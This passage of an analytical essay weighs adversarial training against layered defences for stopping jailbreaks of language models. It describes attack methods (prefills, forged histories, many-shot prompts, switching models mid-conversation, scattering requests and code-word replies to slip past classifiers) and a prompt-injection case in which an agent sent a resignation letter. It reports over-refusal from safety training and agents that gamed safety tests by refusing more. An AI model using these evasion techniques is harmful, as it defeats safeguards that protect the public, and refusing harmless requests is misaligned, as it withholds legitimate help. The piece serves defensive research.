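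The over-refusal sets were small, with 86 requests from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. The drop on WildJailbreak after output-level training is far too large to be chance, but the activation-level method's drop on XSTest is only about seven requests and could be chance. Irpan and colleagues stress that these requests aren't typical of what people ask. If one in a hundred requests to a general chatbot looked as suspicious as those in the tests, the extra refusals after output-level training would affect about one request in 550. At a company that gives advice on medicines or computer security, half of the requests might look that suspicious, and the extra refusals would affect about one request in eleven.

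The 75.5% figure also depends on which training run the researchers chose. They tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and kept the run with the best harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate data. Some other runs scored slightly lower on safety but lost less helpfulness. A company whose customers are nearly all harmless might reasonably have picked one of those.

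More importantly, the training data contained nothing to counteract over-refusal. Developers normally add examples of suspicious-looking requests with proper answers. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that a suitable mixture would solve the problem, but they didn't test this.

Their other results make the expectation plausible. On Gemma 2 27B, the same output-level method cut the average attack success rate from 58% to 10%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 84% to 81%. On Gemma 3 27B, that share fell from 95% to 91%. On Gemini, training on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced helpfulness by about nine points instead of eighteen, although it also stopped fewer attacks. If a given gain in safety always required the same loss of helpfulness, these losses should have been closer together.

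There is less evidence on general ability. Gemini scored 85.4% on the MMLU knowledge test after output-level training against jailbreaks, and a separate table lists 90.3% for the model without this training. Irpan and colleagues don't compare the two scores, and the test conditions may have differed. For the two Gemma 3 models, the corresponding scores were the same or slightly better after training.

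The two kinds of training also led to different styles of refusal, which none of the scores measures. After output-level training, Gemini tended to refuse flatly, perhaps because it had learned specific wordings. After activation-level training, it explained its refusals more and sometimes stayed in the role the user had given it while withholding the harmful details.

### When the context is supposed to matter

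Consistency training is easy to set up for these attacks because they mostly disguise a single prompt, and someone can remove the role-play to recover the plain request. It is harder to apply to attacks that exploit a model's consistency with its earlier statements.

The plain version of a many-shot attack with two hundred invented exchanges would be the last question alone. Training a model to answer both versions identically teaches it to ignore examples, which the shop owner doesn't want. With gradual escalation, removing the earlier turns may change what the last message means, and if that message is just "yes", it has no plain version. The training data would therefore need some pairs where the earlier text should make no difference to the answer and others where it should.

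Irpan and colleagues warn that their training could teach a model to ignore too much of what it reads, and they acknowledge that their tests might miss this. Consistency training can also reinforce a model's existing bad habits. Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that it tended to increase sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in models deliberately trained to misbehave.

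### Correcting the model's own attempts

A newer version of the method may cost less. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained on finished refusals tends to memorise them. In their method, the model writes its own reply to the disguised request at every step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token of that reply. Training reduces the gap

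$$\delta_t = \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{disguised}}) - \log P_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{plain}}).$$

Suppose the model in training opens its reply with "Sure". It gave that word a probability of 60%, while the frozen copy gives it only 0.1%. The gap in log probability is $\ln 600$, about 6.4, and training makes that opening less likely. If both give a token the same probability, the gap is zero and the token needs no correction. "On-policy" means that the current version of the model generates the training text.

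The training seems likely to do little against prefills. The frozen copy also sees the reply so far, and Qi and colleagues found that ordinary assistants often continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Most of the correction may therefore fall on the first few words. Han and colleagues didn't test prefills.

They trained three open models on 100 harmful requests disguised as role-play. For each trained model, they then built a separate attacker, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to write disguises that worked against it. Each attacker had 40 tries at each of 83 new requests. The table gives the attackers' success rates and the open models' scores on science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and following instructions that a program can check, such as using a required format (IFEval).

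| Model and training | Attack success | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, output-level | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, output-level | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
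| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, output-level | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

This protection is impressive, since an attacker that had adapted to the defence had almost no success. But its attacks were in the same style as the training attacks, and each attempt was a single prompt.

The paper's title is more reassuring than its capability scores. Qwen3-8B lost about 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, and all three models scored 8 to 16 points lower on following checkable instructions. This last loss matters most for the uses of context described at the start of this section, because following such instructions requires close attention to exactly what the prompt asks for.

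The older, output-level method did even worse, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because Han and colleagues used ten times the learning rate they used for the on-policy method. After this training, gpt-oss-20b had a 0% attack rate but could hardly answer anything. Its science score of 3.5% was far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This collapse looks more like the result of a badly chosen setting than a consequence of resisting jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues used the same method on other models and saw no such collapse.

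Han and colleagues also write that output-level training made gpt-oss-20b refuse far more harmless requests, but they give no over-refusal rates for any of the models trained against jailbreaks. They did measure over-refusal after separate training that taught models to mention relevant safety facts. In that test, on-policy training left two of three models no worse than before, while the third model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

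### Computing time

On-policy training is slower because the model has to write new replies throughout training. The three jailbreak runs took about 16 hours in total, compared with about 20 minutes for the three output-level runs. The extra time is trivial for models of this size, and a developer only has to run the training once.

Searching for new attacks and training on long ones could make the training take much more compute. Han and colleagues took about 45 hours to train the nine attackers they used for testing, or five hours each. A developer who followed the min-max formula properly would have to keep repeating that search as the model's weights changed. Long attacks also add many tokens. A set of 4,000 many-shot attacks, each with 200 exchanges of 350 tokens, comes to 280 million tokens, compared with 400,000 for the same number of plain 100-token requests.

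Some defences also add work to every reply. The model that Miah and colleagues trained to resist gradual escalation writes an analysis of the user's motives before each answer, even when the user only asks for a recipe.

### What an automated search found

Anthropic has used AI systems to look for defences that need little training and keep the model useful. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of five agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, that worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including jailbreaks. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and learned from the scores. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

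Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect safety score, without degrading capabilities. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. For jailbreaks, the agents worked on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with three kinds of disguise, and the hidden test used a different kind.

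According to the appendix, scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, including jailbreaks. The methods still passed the capability check because the test had only 200 prompts, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. Part of the loss may reflect the check's tolerance, because the agents were searching for the highest safety score that would pass, and such a search tends to use up whatever drop in capability the check allows.

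In a further experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a single safety test. Every team improved its score on that test, but almost none of the improvement carried over to other tests. Refusing more was also an easy way to score well. On one of the tests, HarmBench, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80% of the safety gap, while methods that passed closed 29%. The method that refused the most harmless requests answered only 6% of them.

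The same pattern appeared at a larger scale when twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, to behave better in conversations with an AI auditor. The conversations covered ten kinds of harm. The best accepted version scored 21.6 on a combined scale where 100 would be perfect. Another version scored 48.0, the highest of all, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. On giving harmful help, the accepted version closed 9% of the gap and the rejected one closed 43%. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the over-refusal check.

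This is the best evidence for a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. But the check was strict, since it allowed no clear increase in over-refusal. On an over-refusal scale from 1 to 10, the rejected version averaged 1.87 and the accepted one 1.05. Many companies might accept that increase. Chen and colleagues also note that a week's search doesn't establish a limit, and that a method with the larger gain and no extra refusals may exist.

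A test closer to commercial practice had better results. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Training on about 2,400 of these examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers again rejected any solution that increased over-refusal.

### Is the cost inherent?

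Some over-refusal is unavoidable. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in exactly the same words, and no training can teach a model to distinguish them by the text alone. But any model that refuses dangerous requests has this problem, with or without adversarial training.

Beyond that, most of the measured cost seems to come from the data and the settings. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated system that adjusts both. It mixes harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and ordinary conversations, and changes the proportions after each training run. After the system trained a Qwen model against sycophancy, the model's score on a hard test of general knowledge went from 52.9% to 52.4%. A Llama model of similar size, trained with settings chosen for Qwen and a simpler data mix, fell from 46% to 12% on the same test.

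The system could avoid this damage to Llama only by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary conversations, and the improvement in safety was small. Zhang, Sleight and Benton suggest including safety examples in a model's general training from the start, instead of adding them to a finished assistant. Most academic studies add them afterwards because they start with a model someone else released. They may therefore overstate how much usefulness a model would lose if the company training it built in the same protection.

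Results for consistency-exploiting attacks are similar. Neither Ackerman and Panickssery nor Miah and colleagues found serious over-refusal in the models they trained, and both teams had deliberately included harmless examples in the training data.

The loss of attention to instructions is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in all three of Han and colleagues' models and on all ten of Anthropic's problems. One of the automated agents, working on deception, described how it can arise. The agent was trying to stop a model from abandoning a true belief when the user adds pressure to the question. Training the model to disregard the added text works, but the model may then also disregard useful additions, such as a request to answer in two sentences.

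The agent built pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement planted in the prompt is true, so the model has to respond to the statement's truth and can't ignore everything that comes with the question. It also added harmless format requests that the model should obey. A defence against many-shot attacks would need this kind of paired data. Still, the method that Chen and colleagues reported for deception lowered instruction-following scores by 9.5 to 12 points. The drop may result from training a two-billion-parameter model for half an hour, or it may be a sign that small models can't learn the distinction cleanly.

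In principle, a model could learn to resist harmful patterns while still following useful ones. Two hundred exchanges about stolen passwords and three product descriptions use the same mechanism, but they differ in content, and models can usually recognise harmful content. So the training need not weaken in-context learning on harmless tasks. The two many-shot studies contain a warning and one encouraging result on a simple code, which isn't enough to show how much a real defence would reduce a model's usefulness.

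### Abilities that the studies did not measure

Most of the capability scores in these studies come from tests of knowledge, mathematics and short instructions, which are convenient to run. Irpan and colleagues mainly counted refusals and didn't rate the quality of the answers. Han and colleagues say they didn't test code generation, reasoning over long texts or the quality of conversation. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains in safety survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

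None of these three studies tested whether a trained model can still pick up a house style from examples, stay in character for an hour, or finish a long programming task without contradicting its own earlier decisions. These abilities are most at risk if training weakens a model's tendency to continue as it began. A good test would keep the structure of each attack but make the content harmless. For example, it could use two hundred sample replies in an unusual style, a conversation that moves step by step from boiling an egg to making a difficult soufflé, and a reply that a developer has begun in a particular format. The trained model should continue all three as readily as the original does. The closest existing evidence is Ackerman and Panickssery's comparison of long, harmless conversations, in which the trained model's ordinary answers were worse.

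## Why do some developers and researchers manage the risk instead?

Some developers and security researchers expect a few attacks to succeed however a model is trained. They try to make successful attacks rare, notice them early and limit the damage. Most still train their models against attacks, but they don't want safety to depend on training alone.

Several researchers who work on jailbreaks doubt that any defence can stop every attack. Anil and colleagues, who cite Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts, accept that fully preventing many-shot attacks may be impossible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's newer defences, starts from the premise that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

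### What prompt injection has in common with these attacks

The best-known statements of the argument concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly built site runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which text is only data, but a language model doesn't separate data from instructions, because it only predicts the next token. He writes that the best anyone can hope for is "reducing the likelihood or impact of attacks". He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place to use a language model.

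OpenAI reached a similar conclusion the same month. It wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Consistency-exploiting attacks and prompt injection have a similar root, since nothing in a model's calculation records who wrote the earlier words. But the two problems differ in ways that affect the remedy. Asking the user to confirm a risky step can help against prompt injection, where the user is a stranger's victim, but it achieves nothing when the user is the attacker, as is usually the case in a consistency-exploiting attack. Prompt injection also does most of its damage through actions, such as forwarding a private file, while a consistency-exploiting attack usually aims to get the answer itself. The statements about prompt injection therefore support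 the case for managing consistency-exploiting attacks, but only by analogy.

### Why partial measures add up

Suppose each try at an attack succeeds with probability $s$. After each failed try, the provider notices and closes the account with probability $d$. The attacker succeeds before losing the account with probability

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,d}.$$

If $s$ is 5% and $d$ is 10%, this comes to 34%. Training that cuts $s$ to 1% reduces it to 9%, and monitoring that raises $d$ to 50% reduces it to 10%. Both improvements together reduce it to 2%. Without monitoring, $d$ is zero and a patient attacker always succeeds eventually, however small $s$ is.

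The formula assumes independent tries and a single account. Someone who can open a new account after each ban can keep trying, so a provider also has to recognise returning attackers. David C writes that an attacker usually has to refine an attack, so monitoring for failed attempts to use a system's tools can reveal the attack early. Gradual escalation is harder for a monitor to notice, because most of the messages are harmless and the model is right to answer them.

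### Adding a warning to the prompt

A company that hosts a model can change a request before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt as defences against many-shot attacks about deception. The attacks, which each contained 205 examples, succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, somewhat less often than in the main experiment. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%, while adding a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. The results for shorter attacks were similar.

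The Bayesian account may explain why the two additions have such different effects. Refusals at the start of the prompt make a compliant assistant less likely at first, but the 205 compliant examples that follow outweigh them. A warning may lead the model to treat those examples as part of a trick, and so as weak evidence of how the assistant behaves. In the worked example, this corresponds to bringing $r$ close to 1. The warning's position could also matter, since part of it came after the examples, next to the final question. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

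A warning on every request might make a model suspicious of honest examples too, such as the shop owner's three product descriptions. Anil and colleagues left this problem for later work. In their summary for general readers, they say the more successful methods involve both classifying and modifying the prompt, so a provider could perhaps reserve the warning for prompts that look suspicious. They also said they were watching for variations of the attack that might evade detection. Shortening the context window would have been the simplest way to stop the attack entirely, but they didn't want to take long inputs away from users.

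### Restricting what the interface accepts

Anthropic's developer interface rejects prefills on Claude models from 4.6 onwards, so a prefill fails however the attacker words it. No one has shown that a model trained to resist prefills can withstand every wording. Anthropic says in *Prompting best practices* that it rejects prefills because models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that used prefills no longer need them.

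The same guide gives developers alternatives to prefills. To get a fixed format, they can use a feature that makes the reply fit a given structure. To resume an interrupted reply, they can quote its last words in a user message, so that those words are labelled as the user's, and ask the model to continue. Some developers with honest purposes had been using prefills, as attackers do, to get past unnecessary refusals. Anthropic now tells them that a clear request should be enough because its models refuse more appropriately.

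The restriction covers only the last assistant message. Developers can still write earlier ones, so forged history and many-shot attacks with genuine role markers remain possible.

Anthropic checks that a conversation still matches the reasoning Claude produced in it. This only partly limits forged history, because an attacker can leave the reasoning out. The check began with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for accounts opened on or after 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. It now covers new accounts on several other models and every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation. A user could edit the messages before an encrypted record of reasoning to get Claude to decrypt and print it, and a competitor could then train another model on the result. Anthropic started with new accounts because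 it saw the most abuse of this kind there.

The check also doesn't establish who wrote the visible text. Anthropic lets developers add a turn written by another company's model to the end of a conversation without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning. Applications that combine several models need this, but as a result a conversation can pass the check with assistant messages that Claude never wrote.

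Attackers can also exploit chat services that let users change models partway through a conversation. A user might get a crude answer to a forbidden request from an older model, then switch to a stronger model and ask it to improve the answer. The stronger model receives a history in which the assistant has already complied. Russinovich and Salem proposed preventing forged histories by keeping the history on the provider's servers or signing it, but neither measure would help here because the history is genuine. A service can prevent this attack by keeping the same model throughout a conversation.

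That would be inconvenient for developers, who may want a cheap model for easy steps and a better one for hard steps. Anthropic's developer interface lets them switch models. It drops any reasoning that the new model isn't allowed to read but keeps the visible replies, which this attack depends on. A service could instead pass on a short summary of the earlier replies, since Huang and colleagues found that this often did not reduce the quality of ordinary answers. Whether a summary would also weaken the attack is untested.

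### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

A provider can also run a second system that checks conversations and stops the reply if it finds forbidden content. Anthropic trains its version, Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". In these tests, the rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The earlier system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Testers got past the prompt classifier by scattering the parts of a request through harmless text. They got past the reply classifier by having the model answer in innocent-sounding code words that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then follows the reply as the model writes it.

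This design suits attacks that exploit consistency. A final "yes" looks harmless on its own, but an exchange classifier evaluates it together with the forged offer it accepts. A prefill takes the assistant past the point where it would have refused, but the classifier isn't writing the reply and can flag the exchange at any point. The classifier is still a language model processing text that an attacker chose, so it may have its own weaknesses.

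Paid testers tried to find a single method that would work on eight questions about such weapons. The table counts the methods that got answers to more than five of the eight, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Computation is measured relative to the earlier system.

| System | Methods found | Attempts | Computing cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
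| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

No one found a method that worked on all eight questions against the system in the last row in about 1,700 hours of testing. This suggests an improvement over the system in the first row, but the counts are too small to establish one. If the system in the last row were no better, testers would have found 3.7 methods on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The counts also combine all kinds of jailbreak, so they don't show how the system handles prefills or long escalations.

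The fall in refusals and computing costs is much clearer. Anthropic's first published system refused 0.38% of real requests and raised computing costs by 23%. At a service with a million requests a day, a 0.38% refusal rate means 3,800 refusals and a 0.05% rate means 500, some of which will be attacks. If the system in the first row also added about 23%, the newest one adds less than 1%.

Screening everything with a small classifier first, along with newer models and more efficient software, reduced the compute required from 150 to 27.8. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activity, reduced it to 3.5. Reading that activity takes almost no extra compute because the model produces it anyway. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the system then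 used both scores, weighted about equally, to decide.

Training the probe raised a problem that also matters for gradual escalation. Each training conversation carried one label, harmful or harmless, although a harmful conversation and a harmless one may start in exactly the same way. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token $t$ the weight

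$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score for harm, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ sets how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. They used $\tau = 1$, so a token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can then treat a harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, even if the conversation later turns dangerous. In a conversation that stays harmless, any stretch with a high score dominates the loss, which teaches the probe to avoid false alarms. Miah and colleagues dealt with the same problem by having a model rate every excerpt of every conversation, which takes more labelling.

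Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers less.

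These classifiers cover only the subjects their developers choose. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes one for biology and one for cybersecurity on that model. When a classifier declines a request, a developer can have another model retry it automatically, which reduces the effect of a false alarm. For subjects without a classifier, such as insults, protection has to come from the model's training or other measures.

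### Repairing the defences after an attack

The methods above can all go out of date, so providers also try to shorten the time a new attack works. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether a few observed examples are enough to build a defence. It used a program to generate many variants of a small number of attacks, then fine-tuned a separate guard model on them. After this training, the guard blocked far more attacks, including kinds it had not seen, and refused only modestly more harmless requests.

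OpenAI tries to find the attacks before outsiders do. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that can read pages and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack that agent with hidden instructions. The attacking model proposes an instruction, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacking model receives a record of everything the agent did, including private reasoning that outsiders can't read. It then revises the instruction and tries again. In one case, it planted an email containing hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

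OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that currently work, releases the new version, and starts searching again. This is adversarial training, and it is closer to the min-max formula than fine-tuning on a fixed set of attacks, because each new search targets the updated weights. Developers who talk of managing the risk often train against attacks too. OpenAI built this loop for prompt injection, but developers could use a similar search to look for escalating conversations or invented histories.

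Attacks are less worth developing when the provider blocks them quickly. Testers took 30 hours to find the one serious method against Anthropic's newest classifiers, and that effort is much less worthwhile if the provider blocks the method within two days than if it works for two years. However, a provider can block only the attacks it knows about, and an attacker who has found a reliable method has every reason to use it secretly.

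### Limiting what an agent can do

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer knows that some customers will lie or make threats, so its software caps the refund and flags suspicious cases. The paper recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a human in its position. David C favours a simple rule from an online discussion, that when a model reads text from some party, its permissions should drop to what that party would be allowed. An agent that reads emails from strangers could then use only the tools that a stranger could use.

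A cap like this also works against gradual escalation. A customer might get a shopping agent to agree that a parcel was late, then that the delay was serious, then that it deserves compensation, and finally that the compensation should be $500. If the software caps compensation at $20, the customer can't get more than that, even if the agent stays consistent with everything it has conceded.

Other measures protect only the user. ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the transfer. This helps when a web page has misled the agent, but not when the user is misleading it. Limits on an agent's actions also don't stop it from giving an attacker a forbidden answer. For answers, the equivalent limit would be a model that doesn't have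 the dangerous knowledge.

### Don't these layers fail too?

Skilled testers outside Anthropic's reward programme found methods that got past the system in the third row of the table on every question, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Adaptive attackers have also beaten other published defences.

Those who manage the risk argue that an attacker has to beat all the layers at once. If 5% of attacks succeed against a model and a classifier misses 1% of harmful answers, only 0.05% of attacks get through both, provided that the two fail independently. If the classifier tends to miss the same attacks that beat the model, the figure could be as high as 1%. Combining different kinds of defence should therefore help more than stacking similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this. The probe's scores agreed less with an ordinary classifier's than two ordinary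 classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with a small classifier also worked better than pairing two classifiers, which takes more compute.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has tested models' defences as a whole by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find one method that works on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a subject. It built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

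FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. The test compared finished products, so we can't tell from it how much came from outside layers and how much from training. The prices also apply only to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many working methods. A price of $14,000 would not stop a government or a well-funded group, but it would stop many people who would have paid $58, if they had no easier model to turn to.

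### Could this approach excuse weak models?

A developer who says that no defence is perfect might use this as a reason not to build a good one. David C fears that companies will repeat the mistake made with SQL injection by building language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection. By his account, SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time databases were behind a large share of websites and few of those sites had dealt with the problem.

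One reply is that the outer layers work best around a model that already resists most attacks. In the earlier formula, an attacker facing good monitoring has a 10% chance of succeeding against a model that fails 5% of the time, but a 64% chance against one that fails 47% of the time. Similarly, OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to extract private information from ChatGPT conversations failed because safety training led the model to refuse, and Safe Url is there for the rest.

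FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that some competing developer can already defend against, so a developer whose model falls short can't claim that the problem is unsolvable. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Until somebody requires it, developers can ignore it, and a model that meets it may still fail against newer attacks. But published prices and a common minimum standard make it easier to tell whether a developer is managing the risk or only talking about it.

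### What happens when anyone can download the model?

The hardest objection to answer is that warnings, interface restrictions, classifiers and monitoring all run on the provider's computers, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, shows how much may then depend on the model's own training. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of the model on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but a prefill designed to suggest that the request had already passed a safety check succeeded 99.6% of the time, after about two and a half hours of work. A false claim of special authority did equally well. A third attack, posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, succeeded every time without changes. The answers were nearly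 as good as the model's ordinary work, unlike those that testers got past Anthropic's classifiers.

The same model resisted nearly all of He and Li's many-shot attacks, so a model can strongly resist one attack that exploits consistency while barely resisting another.

FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's own interface, so they don't measure what protection is lost when someone downloads the weights. DeepSeek could have rejected prefills in that interface, as Anthropic does, or blocked an attack that was already public. It can still do both, but not for the copies that people have downloaded. Struppek and colleagues point out that an unchanged attack will keep working on those copies indefinitely.

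One common reply is that open models are behind the best closed ones, so defences on the closed models at least delay misuse. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. On that estimate, the delay would be less than a year.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one measure that would still work after someone downloads the model. An invented history or prefill can't make a model recall something it never learned. Such filtering may work better for subjects that depend on specific facts, such as the recipe for a particular poison, than for skills a model can piece together from harmless material. Someone who has the weights and the missing material can still supply it in the prompt or by fine-tuning. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to judge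 the model before release as if its refusals were already gone, because no later fix will reach every copy.
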